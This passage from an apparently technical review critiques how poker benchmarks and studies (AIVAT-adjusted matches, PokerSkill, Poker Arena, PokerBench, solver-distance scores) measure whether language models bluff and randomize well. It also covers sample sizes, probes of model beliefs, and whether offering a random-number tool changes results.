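In no-limit poker, a few very large pots can decide the result of 5,000 hands. The benchmark therefore adjusts its scores with a method called AIVAT. Whenever the cards or the program's actions could have turned out differently, AIVAT estimates how much better or worse the outcome was than the average of all possible outcomes, and subtracts the difference from the score. If a lucky card raises the value of a model's position from 2 big blinds to 10, AIVAT subtracts 8. Good and bad luck cancel out on average, so the correction reduces noise without favouring either side.

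GPT-5.4 finished ahead of the program by 29.1 big blinds per 100 hands. Averaging over all the hands the program might have held reduced this to 5.5. AIVAT then subtracted 9.6 for lucky cards and 13.8 for favourable actions by the program, which left −17.8. Claude Opus 4.6 also finished ahead, by 20.9, but its adjusted score was −20.4. Without the correction, both models would have appeared to play better than the program, although it was outplaying them.

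According to Provost and colleagues, AIVAT needs only a tenth as many hands for the same precision. But it still measures the average result against a particular opponent, so it can't reveal a weakness that this opponent never exploits.

### Predictable play without a penalty

Provost and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark detects expected-value mistakes but not frequency mistakes. Their prompt adds to the problem by telling the models that their sole objective is to maximize expected value against a program that approximates an equilibrium. A model that always took the same action from an equilibrium mix would have followed these instructions perfectly and lost nothing.

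Provost and colleagues also charted how two of the models played each type of starting hand before any shared cards appeared. When the opponent opened with a raise, GPT-5.3 raised again only with its best hands and called with almost all the others, so an observant opponent would know that a second raise meant a very strong hand. The models mixed their actions much less than the program did, and Provost and colleagues call them "likely highly exploitable". They inferred this from the charts and did not measure how much an opponent would win by exploiting the models.

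The charts don't show whether the models were trying to mix. In one hand, GPT-5.3 held a queen and a nine and faced a raise. It called, writing that the hand "can mix into some 3-bets, but flatting is the highest-EV baseline". A 3-bet is a second raise, and flatting means just calling. The reply evidently reflects that good players sometimes raise with this hand, but it treats calling as the better default. One reply can't show how often the model reasons this way, but if it always does, it will never raise with the hand. The models in Foster's matching-pennies game similarly worked out a mix and then argued for one action.

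In the same reply, GPT-5.3 also wrongly thought that its two cards were of the same suit. It made such mistakes in about 2% of its hands, and all the language models made them at times. Claude Opus 4.5 once misread an eight among the shared cards as a king, considered bluffing by pretending to hold a king, and then checked. Misreading cards can therefore affect bluffing as well as winnings, and a randomizer would not correct it.

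In Kuhn poker, winnings against a fixed equilibrium opponent can fail to reveal large mistakes. *AlphaExploitem* gives exact results for a set of hand-made players. One of them, Nit, never bluffs and bets or calls only with the king. Another, Maniac, bets every jack and every king and calls every bet with the queen. Averaged over both seats, each breaks even against an equilibrium opponent, just as a perfect player would, but loses 0.25 chips per hand against a best response. Part of Nit's loss comes from folding every queen to a bet. A player who never bluffed but otherwise played as well as possible, which includes checking the king when acting first, would lose only 1/18 of a chip per hand (about 0.056) against a best response.

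A third player bets every queen but never bets a jack or a king. It loses 0.166 chips per hand to equilibrium play and 0.217 to a best response. Most of the loss occurs even against equilibrium play because betting the queen is an expected-value mistake. A benchmark that used an equilibrium opponent would rank this player below Nit and Maniac, although it is the least exploitable of the three.

The rise from GPT-4's score to GPT-5.3's therefore shows that the newer model makes fewer or smaller expected-value mistakes, but not whether it randomizes better. Provost and colleagues want to add an adaptive opponent so that the benchmark can also measure exploitability.

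### Better scores from expert guidance

A model can improve its score on this benchmark without a randomizer. In *PokerSkill*, Li, Wang and Huang (2026) gave models written guidance from experienced poker players. Before each decision, a program classifies the model's hand, the shared cards and the betting so far, and selects the relevant advice. It also works out how many bets a hand of that strength can support, and usually reduces the legal actions to a short list for the model to choose from.

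Li and colleagues used the same opponent and at least 5,000 hands per model. With the guidance, GPT-5.5's loss fell from 13.2 to 5.7 big blinds per 100 hands (a 57% reduction), Claude Opus 4.6's from 20.4 to 8.0 (61%), and Claude Opus 4.7's from 17.0 to 8.7 (49%). The paper calls its error margins standard errors in one place and 95% intervals in another. If they are standard errors, the improvement for Opus 4.7 could easily be due to chance.

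The guidance gives action frequencies only as text. For play before the shared cards are dealt, tables for 12 situations list how often to take each action with each hand. For the last betting round, the text specifies how many bluffs to make for a given bet size. Li and colleagues describe no step in which the system draws a random number, and they call it deterministic apart from the language model. Any mixing after the first betting round would then have to come from the model's own sampling. The paper's runs used a temperature of 1, but the code for *PokerSkill* defaults to 0.3, so others who run it may see less variation.

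The prompt's rule for the last round is also easy to misread. It sets the share of bluffs in the range at the bet divided by the sum of the pot and the bet, which is one half for a pot-sized bet. In the one-bet game, one half is the correct ratio of bluffs to strong bets, so one bet in three should be a bluff. A model that took the rule literally would bluff with half of its bets. Elsewhere the same prompt correctly gives a ratio of two strong bets to one bluff, and a randomizer would not resolve the conflict between the two figures.

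Li and colleagues print one complete hand, in which GPT-5.5 holds the five and four of clubs. In the second and third betting rounds, the program listed only one action, so the model had no choice to randomize. By the last round, the model had missed its straight and could choose between a large bluff, a small bet and a check. It bet 21 big blinds into a pot of 28. It reasoned that a check would almost always lose and that the opponent had shown weakness.

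That reasoning would apply to nearly every worthless hand in the same position, so a model that followed it each time would bluff with all of them. The prompt encourages this with the false claim that a hand with no chance at showdown has nothing to lose by bluffing, when it can lose the 21 big blinds. If the one-bet game is a fair model of the last round, the bettor should make three bluffs for every seven bets of this size with strong hands. An equilibrium opponent would fold three times in seven, and a bluff would earn the same as a check on average, so bluffing every time would not lower a model's score on the benchmark. Better guidance could reduce a model's losses here while making its play more predictable.

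Li and colleagues also replaced the language model in their system with a program that always took the first action on the list, so it never randomized. It lost 13.2 big blinds per 100 hands. GPT-5.5 lost the same amount with an ordinary prompt, and GPT-5.3 lost slightly more in the earlier test. A player that never randomizes can therefore match the best unaided models in these two studies. The changing cards may still make such a program's bets hard to read, as explained earlier, but neither study measured this.

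### Tournaments between language models

In a tournament, a model's winnings depend on the weaknesses of the other models. PokerBattle held one in October 2025. In February 2026, Google DeepMind and the competition website Kaggle held another on their Game Arena platform, where the top eight models on the poker leaderboard played two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Kelly wrote that the models would have to infer their opponents' hands and adapt to their styles of play. If its opponents don't adapt, a predictable model may lose nothing by being predictable, or may even win because its habits happen to work against them.

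The hand-made Kuhn players show how this can happen. Besides Nit and Maniac, *AlphaExploitem* has a Calling Station, which never bluffs but calls far too often. Suppose these three and an equilibrium player play long matches against one another. Averaging over the six possible deals for each pair and seat gives the following winnings, in chips per hand.

| Player | Against Nit | Against Maniac | Against Calling Station | Against equilibrium | Total |
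|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nit (never bluffs) | – | −0.083 | +0.292 | 0 | +0.208 |
| Equilibrium | 0 | 0 | +0.096 | – | +0.096 |
| Maniac (always bluffs the jack) | +0.083 | – | −0.125 | 0 | −0.042 |
| Calling Station | −0.292 | +0.125 | −0.096 | – | −0.263 |

Nit wins the tournament, ahead of a player who cannot be exploited. Its profit comes from the Calling Station, which calls and loses nearly every time Nit bets a king. Maniac is exactly as exploitable as Nit but finishes third, because the Calling Station also calls its bluffs. If a player who never bets and folds to every bet replaced the Calling Station, Maniac would come first by a wide margin. The ranking therefore depends on who else takes part, even when each player's strategy stays the same.

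Language models may share habits because their developers train them in similar ways. If most of them call too often, a model that never bluffs will do well, and observers may credit it with good judgement about when to bluff. If most fold too often, a model that always bluffs will do well and look skilled at deception. The models may also fail to notice such habits, as the two alternating copies of Llama-3-70B did in matching pennies.

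Luck makes tournament results even harder to interpret. GPT-5.4's actual result over 5,000 hands differed from its luck-adjusted result by 47 big blinds per 100 hands, while the adjusted scores of GPT-5.3 and Kimi K2.5 differed by only 25. Without the adjustment, a match of the same length could therefore easily put the weaker of two models ahead. Part of the AIVAT correction for luck also relies on knowing the opponent's strategy, but when two language models play each other, neither model's probabilities are known in advance.

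### What an adaptive opponent can win

A player that acts with the wrong frequency can lose to an opponent that learns. *AlphaExploitem* indicates how large such losses can be by testing a program that reads the record of earlier hands. Besides Kuhn poker, the paper tests the program in Leduc hold'em, a larger game with six cards and two betting rounds. The table compares the program, in big blinds per hand, with an equilibrium player and with a best response to each weak player, averaged over the weak players.

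| Game and weak players | Equilibrium player | Adaptive program | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn, met in training | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Kuhn, not met in training | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Leduc, met in training | 0.41 | 1.10 | 1.53 |
| Leduc, not met in training | 0.53 | 1.16 | 1.92 |

Against unfamiliar players, the program won more than twice as much as equilibrium play would have, and between half and two thirds of the maximum possible. When the researchers hid the record of earlier hands, its winnings against the unfamiliar Leduc players fell from 1.16 to 0.52, about what an equilibrium player would win. A weak player's score can therefore depend heavily on whether its opponent remembers earlier hands.

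All of these opponents were simple programs, not language models. When their strategies called for mixing, they drew each action at random, so the adaptive program was exploiting badly chosen rates, not a failure to carry them out. A language model that played like Nit would lose the same amount in the same way whether it had decided never to bluff or had aimed for the right rate but checked every jack.

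An adaptive opponent also needs time to detect a player who never bluffs. In the one-bet game, a third of an expert's bets are bluffs, so a caller who calls eight of them has about a 4% chance of finding a strong hand every time. A bettor who never bluffs bets in half of the deals, and an equilibrium caller calls half of those bets, so the caller will usually have seen eight strong hands after about 32 deals. The caller could notice even sooner that the player bets in only half of the deals, while an expert would bet in three quarters.

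The opponent would take much longer to learn in Texas hold'em. Li and colleagues distinguish about 60 betting patterns after the first round, and a model may bluff at a different rate in each pattern and at each bet size. The opponent sees the model's cards only at a showdown, which slows learning further. A match of a few hundred hands might end before the opponent had learned much, and the model's score would then look like a score against a fixed opponent. Longer matches are expensive, since the 5,000 hands with GPT-5.4 cost $1,915 and took 636 hours.

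A researcher can avoid the wait by measuring the model's probabilities and calculating the best response directly. Kuhn poker has only 12 decision points, because each of the three cards can occur with four betting histories. With 200 replies at each point, or 2,400 in all, the researcher would know every rate to within about seven percentage points. Chance variation in the replies would make even a perfect player look slightly exploitable, unless the researcher split the data as Foster did. A calculation based only on rates would also miss a model that alternated, unless the test showed the model its earlier hands and the calculation accounted for them. Li and colleagues put the game tree of two-player no-limit hold'em at more than 10^164 points, far too many to measure this way.

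The table shows how each kind of opponent affects the score of a model that randomizes badly, and how readers are likely to misinterpret that score.

| Opponent | Effect of poor randomizing on winnings | Likely misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed and near equilibrium | None, if the model uses only actions from the equilibrium mix | A predictable model seems as skilled as one that mixes well |
| Other language models | A gain or a loss, depending on the habits of the field | A lucky match of habits seems like skill at bluffing |
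| Adaptive | A loss that grows as the opponent learns | A model that can't carry out its strategy seems not to have one, or a short match hides the weakness |
| Full best response | The largest possible loss | A weakness that few real opponents would find seems like a practical one |

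## Scores based on counted or judged bluffs

Winnings can hide a player's habits, so some researchers score the bluffs directly. They count bluffs, ask another model to judge them, or compare each action with the output of a solver, a program that computes near-equilibrium strategies. These scores need a standard for how often a player should bluff, but some lack one.

### Poker Arena's bluffing formula

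In *Poker Arena*, Singla, Garg and Singh (2026) had seven language models play 50 tournaments of no-limit Texas hold'em, each 20 hands long. They scored each model from 0 to 1 on nine skills, including bluffing. They counted a bet or raise as a bluff if it came after the first three shared cards appeared and the hand's estimated chance of winning (its equity) was below 35%.

Let S be the share of bluffs that made every opponent fold, I the share that a judge model considers intentional, and T the share on boards that favour bluffing. Let f_b be the share of the player's bets and raises that are bluffs, and f_c the share of its calls with an equity below 35%. The bluffing score is

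0.40 S + 0.25 I + 0.20 T + 0.15 × min(1, 0.5 f_c / max(f_b, 0.01))

xAI's Grok 4 made six bluffs. Four worked, the judge considered all six intentional, and five came on favourable boards. Bluffs were 5.5% of its bets and raises, and it made 10.5% of its calls with weak hands. The four terms are therefore 0.267, 0.250, 0.167 and 0.143, which add up to a score of about 0.83, the highest of the seven models.

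No term compares the bluffing rate with an equilibrium rate. The rate appears only in the last term, which rises as bluffs become rarer, up to a cap of 1 before weighting. A player with Grok's calling habits reaches the cap when bluffs fall to 5.25% of its bets. Grok's score would have dropped to 0.71 if a third of its bets had been bluffs and nothing else had changed. A third is the equilibrium share in the one-bet game with a pot-sized bet. The term also rises when a model calls more often with weak hands, which is usually a bad habit. A model that never bluffs still gets 0.15 if at least 2% of its calls are with weak hands.

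The term for favourable boards hardly separates good bluffs from bad ones. A board counts as favourable if it contains an ace, king or queen, a pair, three cards of one suit, or only cards ranked nine or below. About 83% of possible three-card boards meet at least one condition, as do 89% of four-card boards and 95% of five-card boards. Grok's five favourable boards out of six is about what a player would get by ignoring the board.

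The largest term in this score depends on bet size. In the one-bet game, an equilibrium caller folds to a half-pot bet a third of the time and to a double-pot bet two thirds of the time. Switching from the smaller bluff to the larger would raise a player's score by 0.13, even though a bluff earns nothing on average at either size.

Singla and colleagues say that a score above 0.70 indicates a model that bluffs "at appropriate frequencies" and on good boards. But a model that seldom bluffs, ignores the board and always writes that its hand is weak can score about 0.57 even if no opponent folds. It would pass 0.70 if 34% of its bluffs worked. If those bluffs were pot-sized bets with worthless hands, it would lose about a third of the pot per bluff on average.

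Grok's score also rests on only six bluffs, four of which succeeded. That result is compatible with a true success rate from about 30% to 90% (a 95% interval), and this uncertainty alone could put the score anywhere from 0.68 to 0.92. One more call by an opponent would have lowered the score by 0.07. Singla and colleagues require 20 bluffs for full confidence, so Grok's score has low confidence by their rule. A model that bluffed only once could get a perfect score.

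### What the judge can tell

The judge model receives the cards, the pot, the equity and the player's written reasoning, and decides whether the reasoning shows that the player knew its hand was weak. This helps to distinguish a bluff from a bet by a model that misread its cards, which a count of weak bets cannot do. But the judge gives full marks to a player that writes "my hand is weak, so I will bet" whether it is following a rule to bet every weak hand, acting on a random draw or responding to an opponent who folds too much.

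The judge may also not be independent of the players. Singla and colleagues write that it comes from a model family outside the tournament, but their appendix lists GPT-5.4-mini as the judge, and GPT-5.4 played in the tournament.

One of their example hands shows that a player can think it is bluffing when it has the better hand. Grok held an ace and an eight on a board of 2, 10, 3 and another 2. It described its hand as "air", bet twice and made DeepSeek V3.1 fold a king and a jack. Singla and colleagues count the hand towards Grok's bluffing score, but Grok was ahead, and only 6 of the 44 unseen cards would have let DeepSeek overtake it. Given both players' cards, Grok's equity was about 86%, far above the limit of 35%.

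In another example, Kimi K2 bet with the queen and jack of hearts on a board with three more hearts and wrote that it had a queen-high flush. Singla and colleagues call this a hallucination and put the hand's equity at about 35%, but five hearts make a flush, so Kimi had read its hand correctly. If the scoring software also missed the flush, it could count a bet with a very strong hand as a bluff.

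### A mixing score that ignores the cards

Poker Arena has a separate score for mixing strategies. It groups a model's actions by betting round and table position. For each group with at least 10 actions, it subtracts the share of the most common action from 1, then averages the results. Singla and colleagues call this score action entropy, although entropy is a different formula that uses the shares of all the actions.

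The groups do not take the player's cards into account. A player who always folds the worst 60% of hands, calls with the next 25% and raises with the best 15% never randomizes, but still gets 0.40, which is within the range of 0.35 to 0.55 that Singla and colleagues give as typical of equilibrium play.

In the one-bet game with a pot-sized bet, the score even ranks players in the wrong order. The table shows the scores four kinds of bettor would get, with all hands counted and with only the worthless hands counted.

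| Play with worthless hands | Share of all hands bet | Mixing score | Score from worthless hands only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never bluffs | 50% | 0.50 | 0 |
| Bluffs half, at random | 75% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Bluffs every second one | 75% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Always bluffs | 100% | 0 | 0 |

The player who never bluffs gets the highest possible score for two actions because half of the hands are strong, so the variety in its actions comes from the shuffled deck. True entropy would rank the four players in the same order. Scoring only the worthless hands corrects the ranking but still can't distinguish random bluffing from strict alternation.

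In Texas hold'em, the same correction needs far more data. The seven models took about 1,300 actions each (9,115 in total), and a player can be dealt 1,326 different pairs of cards. Each model acted about once per possible pair on average, even before counting differences in the shared cards and the betting. One action can't show whether a model would act differently if dealt the same hand again.

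### Bluffs compared with value bets

A count of bluffs is more informative when compared with the number of value bets, which are bets a player makes with a strong hand, hoping for a call. Kuhn poker suits this comparison because an equilibrium player bets the jack about a third as often as the king.

Cheng and colleagues report how often three small models bet with each card when they could check or bet. Their paper refers once to bluffing with the king, apparently by mistake, since the table gives those figures for the jack and the game's instructions make the jack the lowest card. The figures combine both seats. In equilibrium, the combined rate for the jack can be anywhere from 17% to 33%, depending on which equilibrium strategy the first player uses. The jack's rate is always about a third of the king's, so the ratio between them is a better standard than the jack's rate alone.

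The last column of the table shows the share of bluffs among the bets that an opponent with the queen would face, assuming the same rates in both seats. Calling with the queen wins 3 chips against the jack and loses 1 against the king, so it breaks even when a quarter of the bets are bluffs.

| Model and language | Bets jack | Bets queen | Bets king | Jack rate ÷ king rate | Bluffs among bets facing a queen |
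|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 17–33% | 0% | 50–100% | 0.33 | 25% |
| Gemma-4-E4B-it, English | 1.3% | 42.9% | 92.2% | 0.01 | 1% |
| Qwen3-4B, English | 23.3% | 80.1% | 94.7% | 0.25 | 20% |
| Qwen3-4B, Arabic | 47.4% | 68.2% | 84.9% | 0.56 | 36% |
| Qwen3-4B, average of 8 languages | 34.5% | 71.7% | 88.0% | 0.39 | 28% |
| Ministral-3-3B, English | 47.7% | 66.6% | 85.6% | 0.56 | 36% |
| Ministral-3-3B, Hebrew | 41.4% | 46.4% | 55.1% | 0.75 | 43% |

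Qwen bluffs with the jack too rarely in some languages and too often in others, so an opponent with the queen should fold to its bets in English and call them in Arabic. Its average bluffing rate with the jack is still close to one third, so a simple count would make it look like an expert bluffer. Qwen also bets the queen most of the time, which equilibrium play never does.

Ministral bluffs less often in Hebrew than in English, but its value bets fall even more, so bluffs are a larger share of its bets. In Hebrew, its betting rates with the three cards differ by only 14 percentage points. A player that decided by coin toss would bet each card half of the time. When Ministral faced a bet in Hebrew while holding the king, which cannot lose, it folded 23.7% of the time, and 20.9% of its actions were invalid. Its high share of bluffs probably reflects trouble with the game more than boldness.

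Chance explains little of these differences, because each language has several thousand decisions with the jack. The format may explain some of them. Cheng and colleagues had the models play three-hand matches, won by whoever had more chips at the end. A player who has won at least three chips in the first two hands can't be overtaken in the third, so their play in that hand can't change who wins. A player who is behind may need to take risks that would be unwise in a single hand. The equilibrium rates for one hand are therefore only an approximate standard for these matches.

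### Agreement with the solver's favourite action

Another method is to give the model a single decision and check whether it picks the right action. For *PokerBench*, Zhuang, Gupta and colleagues (2025) collected 11,000 poker decisions with solver answers. They kept only decisions where the solver chose one action more than half the time, and counted that action as correct. GPT-4, a model from 2023, picked the correct type of action 65.5% of the time, while a small Llama-3 model trained on similar decisions reached 80.6%.

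This kind of score favours a fully predictable player. Suppose the solver bets 60% of the time and checks 40%. A player who always bets gets every such decision right, while one who follows the solver's strategy exactly gets 60% right on average. Zhuang and colleagues argue that any strategy close to equilibrium must agree with their answers, but this is true only of the action such a strategy takes most often, not of each action it takes.

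The sampling settings can also hide a model's mixing. Zhuang and colleagues used a temperature of 0.1 and a top-p of 0.95. If a model answered directly, with a single token for each action, and gave "bet" a probability of 60% and "check" 40% at temperature 1, lowering the temperature to 0.1 would raise the probability of "bet" to 98.3%. Top-p sampling would then normally discard "check". A model with exactly the right probabilities would therefore bet every time and get full marks.

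The method treats many correct bluffs as mistakes. In the one-bet game with a half-pot bet, a solver checks two-thirds of its worthless hands, so only a model that never bluffs is scored as correct on all of them. If the answers were also used as training data, they would teach the model never to bluff with that bet size.

The trained Llama model did play passively. In 1,000 hands against GPT-4, it bet or raised 0.31 times per betting round on the second and third rounds, compared with 0.82 for GPT-4. Training on the most common action might have caused this, but Zhuang and colleagues point to other problems, including a type of bet by GPT-4 that was rare in the training data. GPT-4 won the match, but 1,000 hands are too few to measure its advantage reliably.

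A review of the same hands showed a habit that could not be seen in the accuracy score: before any shared cards appeared, GPT-4 raised again only with two aces, two kings, or an ace and king of the same suit. These raises gave away its hand much as GPT-5.3's did. GPT-4 was too cautious in this first round and too aggressive in the later ones, so a single bluffing rate for the whole game would have averaged two opposite faults.

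Accuracy is still some evidence of skill. Zhuang and colleagues had three versions of the Llama model from different stages of training play 50,000 hands against one another, and the version with the higher accuracy won each match. But this doesn't show that the winners randomized well, because their opponents do not learn and so could not have learned to exploit predictable play.

### Distance from the whole solver strategy

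Wang and colleagues asked models for a probability for every action and compared the answers with the solver's probabilities. Their measure is the average absolute difference across actions. For a decision between two actions, this equals the gap between the stated and correct rates.

Suppose again that the solver bets 60% of the time. A model that answers 51% has an error of 0.09, one that answers 100% has an error of 0.40, and one that answers 49% has an error of 0.11. A score based on the favourite action would count the first two answers as correct and the third as wrong, although the third is much closer to the solver's 60% than the second. The error also depends on the number of available actions, so adding a third action that neither the solver nor the model used would lower the error of the 100% answer from 0.40 to 0.27.

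Wang and colleagues tested eight model configurations on unseen hands. With an ordinary prompt, the average error was 0.211, and the models' favourite action matched the solver's 57.2% of the time. In the main condition, the prompt also included a rule drawn from the solver's strategy. The rule contrasted the hand with others the solver plays differently in the same situation. The average error fell to 0.100, and agreement on the favourite action rose to 76.1%.

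One example uses a ten and a nine on a board of 8, 6 and 5, after a bet and a raise. Without the rule, the model mostly folded, because only a seven would complete its straight. The solver never folds this hand and mixes calls and raises. The rule included a comparison with a jack and a four, a hand that also needs a seven but that the solver folds. With the rule, the model moved towards the solver's mixture.

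Explanations helped the models more than raw numbers did. When the prompt listed figures such as the hand's expected value without a rule, the error rose to 0.256. When it showed the steps that led to the hand's place in a simplified model of the solver, but no comparison with other hands, the error was 0.173. Wang and colleagues separately analysed the cases where the models found the right favourite action with the ordinary prompt, with those steps and with the full rule. In these cases, the full rule reduced the error by 38.8% compared with the steps alone, an improvement that a score based on the favourite action would not have shown.

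The method also reduced the error from 0.174 to 0.105 in a small version of Liar's Dice, where players bluff about hidden dice.

These improvements are in selection only, because the models wrote down percentages and no program recorded which actions they would then take. Jang and colleagues found with simpler distributions that a model can state probabilities accurately and still give the same answer nearly every time. A model with an error of zero on this test might therefore never bluff in a real game. The models also had help that a player at the table would lack, because a solver had to analyse each situation to supply the rule.

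A large distance from the solver's strategy does not always mean that a player will lose more money either. In Kuhn poker, the first player can bet neither the jack nor the king, or bet the jack one time in three and the king every time. Both strategies are perfect, but a player who used one would have a large error if the solver had returned the other. In the one-bet game, a player who bluffs with every red worthless hand and checks every black one would have an error of 0.50 on each worthless hand, although an opponent who can't see the colours couldn't exploit this pattern.

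Calculating exploitability avoids this problem but requires a complete strategy. Wang and colleagues calculated it for their simplified model of the solver in two last-round situations and found that a best response to that model would gain only about 0.35% of the pot. They did not calculate it for the language models, which had answered isolated questions.

### How many chances to bluff a test needs

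To measure how a model actually plays, a researcher has to observe repeated choices, and small samples can mislead. Suppose a model should bluff one time in three but really bluffs one time in four. Let p₀ be the target rate and p₁ the actual rate. For a two-sided test at the usual 5% significance level, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference (a power of 80%), the number of bluffing chances needed is approximately

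n = [1.96 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)²

With these rates, n is about 240. Showing that two models bluff at different rates requires a larger n, because chance affects both measurements.

| Actual rate, when the target is 1/3 | Chances needed to detect the difference | Chances per model, if another model bluffs 1/3 of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 |
| 1/6 | 55 | 105 |
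| 1/4 | 240 | 470 |
| 0.30 | 1,540 | 3,060 |

A short test can therefore detect a model that never bluffs, but it can't distinguish a good bluffer from a slightly cautious one. Grok's six bluffs are far too few for fine comparisons.

A bluffing chance is a decision where the player has a hand to bluff with and may bet. In the one-bet game where strong and worthless hands are equally common, 240 chances take about 480 deals. In Kuhn poker, the second player gets the jack in a third of the hands and can bluff only if the first player checks. At equilibrium, 240 chances would take between 720 and 1,440 hands in that seat, depending on how often the first player bets. Texas hold'em would need far more, because the correct rate changes with the cards, the betting and the bet size. Combining these situations gives a larger sample, but no single correct rate applies to all of it.

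The calculation assumes that the choices are independent. At temperature 0, running one prompt 240 times normally gives no more information than running it once. If the harness uses 12 wordings and the model answers each one the same way every time, the effective sample size is closer to 12 than to 240. A model that keeps a running quota of bluffs creates the opposite problem, because its bluffing rate will look more accurate than a true randomizer's and the usual formula will give too wide an error margin.

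Detecting a pattern requires a separate comparison, such as between the bluffing rate after a bluff and the rate after a check. If those rates are 30% and 70%, about 24 choices after a bluff and 24 after a check are enough for 80% power, but if they are 45% and 55%, it takes about 390 of each. A test that measures the overall rate well can therefore easily miss a mild tendency to alternate.

### Other causes of an odd bluffing rate

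Even a precise bluffing rate is not enough to determine why a model bluffs that often. The cause may be poor randomizing, unwillingness to bluff, or a wrong belief about the opponent. Suppose the caller in the one-bet game calls half of all pot-sized bets. A sensible bettor who wrongly expects 40% will bluff with every worthless hand, and one who wrongly expects 60% will never bluff.

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* examined such beliefs in three open-weight models. One of its games was a larger form of Kuhn poker, with three players, 20 cards and up to three rounds of betting. The researchers trained simple linear models, called probes, to predict an opponent's card from a language model's internal activations just before it chose an action. The probes predicted the card more accurately than the language model did when asked.

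When updating their beliefs, the models also systematically gave extra weight to the first and most recent events in a game, and their updates became less consistent as play went on. A model with these faults might bluff too much for the rest of a match because its opponent happened to fold early, so its bluffing rate would depend on the order of the hands.

A model can also hold accurate beliefs and fail to act on them. The researchers calculated that the models would have earned more in about 95% of games by acting optimally on the beliefs the probes found. When they put those beliefs into the prompt, the models' choices followed them more closely, but their payoffs did not consistently improve. A preference for particular action letters explained part of the shortfall, much like the label and order effects in matching pennies.

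Poor randomizing cannot explain all of this. Some of the games were repeated choices between two actions against an opponent who played a fixed strategy and did not react to earlier rounds. One action is then at least as good as the other on average, so a player who knows the opponent's strategy does not need to randomize. A model that still picks the worse action may do the same in poker, where an observer could mistake this for a failed attempt to randomize.

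The probes also cast doubt on asking a model which bluffing rate it is aiming for. In games whose equilibrium is mixed, the probes recovered the equilibrium probabilities more accurately than the models stated them. A similar program that saw only the payoffs in the prompt did little better than chance, so the language models seem to have done some of the calculation themselves. A wrong answer about the equilibrium is therefore weak evidence that a model hasn't worked it out. A correct probe reading is also weak evidence that the model is trying to play the equilibrium, because a probe can find information that the model never uses when it chooses an action.

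## Whether to provide randomness, and how to design the test

A researcher who can't tell why a model rarely bluffs could give it a randomizer. If the model then bluffs at a sensible rate, it may already have had a strategy and lacked only the means to carry it out. But having a randomizer may also change how the model reasons about the game, and some systems that people use don't have one.

### A weakness that is not about deception

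If a model works out that it should bluff with half of its worthless hands and is willing to do so, but then checks all of them, a line of code could supply the missing random draw, which is not itself deceptive. Replies often mention this limitation. In the task where Foster stated the probabilities and gave no tool, a keyword search found statements that the model could not randomize in 68% of Qwen's replies and 88% of Nemotron's. Gemma described the outcome of an imaginary draw in 65% of its replies, but whenever the probabilities were unequal it chose the more likely letter.

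Unpredictability is part of bluffing well, so a model that lacks it is a worse bluffer on its own. But its unaided score is a poor guide to how it would bluff with a tool, since Foster's six models followed stated probabilities closely as soon as they had one. A company that relied on the unaided score could conclude that its model cannot bluff when the model only needs a random number.

A randomizer can also make a model look less deceptive if deception is measured by counting bluffs. In the one-bet game with a bet of twice the pot, the bettor should bluff with two thirds of the worthless hands. A model that always takes the more likely action bluffs with all of them and earns 0.50 chips per deal against a caller who knows this. If it uses the randomizer correctly, it bluffs a third less often and earns 0.83 chips per deal.

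### Tools in real deployments

Many AI agents can run code, so a test without a randomizer may withhold a tool that the agent would have in deployment. In *Husky Hold'em Benchmark*, Kumar, Nguyen and colleagues had models write poker programs, improve them in five stages and enter them in a six-player tournament. A program can call a random number function, so its bluffing rate depends on the probabilities in the code. The more successful models tended to write balanced or aggressive players, while the less successful ones wrote more defensive players. However, the tournament ranks whole programs, so a high rank may reflect good engineering as much as good bluffing.

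Writing a program also doesn't guarantee the right probabilities. Silva's model wrote code that gave each action equal probability, even in games that called for unequal ones. And an agent that can draw a random number may not do so while negotiating or playing a hand. Foster's Gemma had a tool for this at every decision, but used it only about 4% of the time when its own prize was larger.

The unaided test matches the conditions of use for a system with no tools, such as a customer-service chatbot that can only write replies. Even so, the model may be able to vary its choices by generating a random string, as in String Seed of Thought, or by using a session number that the customer can't see. The number has to be private so that the customer can't use it to predict the choice, which is also why a poker player who randomizes by suit has to use a hidden card.

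### Whether the offer is a hint

With a randomizer, the score depends on both the model and the tool. But an unaided score also depends on more than the model, because the temperature and other sampling settings affect how often the model bluffs. More importantly, a random number contains no information about poker, so the model still has to choose the bluffing rate. Dai and colleagues instead trained models to call a solver, which returns a recommended action along with figures such as the hand's chance of winning. A model with that tool could bluff well without knowing anything about bluffing rates.

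The wording of the offer is a bigger problem. Foster's prompt described a random number tool as "available if you find it useful" and left every other decision to the model. That is about as neutral as an offer can be, but a model might still infer from the mention of random numbers that they mattered. Yang's harness gave a stronger hint by telling the model that it could use the randomly suggested horse if it wished to randomize.

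Foster's results partly ease this worry. If mentioning a tool were enough to make a model mix, Gemma would have mixed in every version of the game. It seldom used the tool except when Row's prize was at its lowest value, where it had little reason to prefer either action. Bluffing and checking with a worthless hand are also worth the same against an equilibrium caller, so offering a tool may affect bluffing more than it affected Row's play.

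A researcher can measure the effect of offering a randomizer by including a paragraph of the same length about another tool, such as a calculator, in the control condition. Foster's control had no such paragraph. A researcher can also list the randomizer among several ordinary tools to make it less conspicuous.

### Single lies and many copies

Many real deceptions happen once. A seller who hides a fault in a used car usually meets each buyer a single time, and the buyer has no record of the seller's earlier claims. In a single deal of the one-bet game, a bluff earns 1 − 2c chips on average, where c is the chance of a call. Against someone who calls 30% of the time, that is 0.4 chips, so the bettor should bluff. Success depends on judging how suspicious the other person is, and random numbers don't help with that. For a researcher studying this kind of deception, equilibrium bluffing rates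 are the wrong measure, with or without a randomizer.

A widely used model, however, differs from a single seller because thousands of buyers may deal with copies of it and share what they learn. Foster points out that people who delegate decisions to the same model may all inherit its habits, so experience against one copy could help an opponent against the others. If every copy hides the fault in the same circumstances, buyers will learn to ask for an inspection then, even though each of them buys only one car. The copies would then need to behave differently from one another. Foster leaves open whether such habits persist from one setting to another.

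The unaided score is the better guide to how a system without tools will perform, while the aided score better indicates what the model could do with modest help. A claim that a model cannot bluff needs the aided score, because supplying random numbers takes almost no effort.

### How people manage without aids

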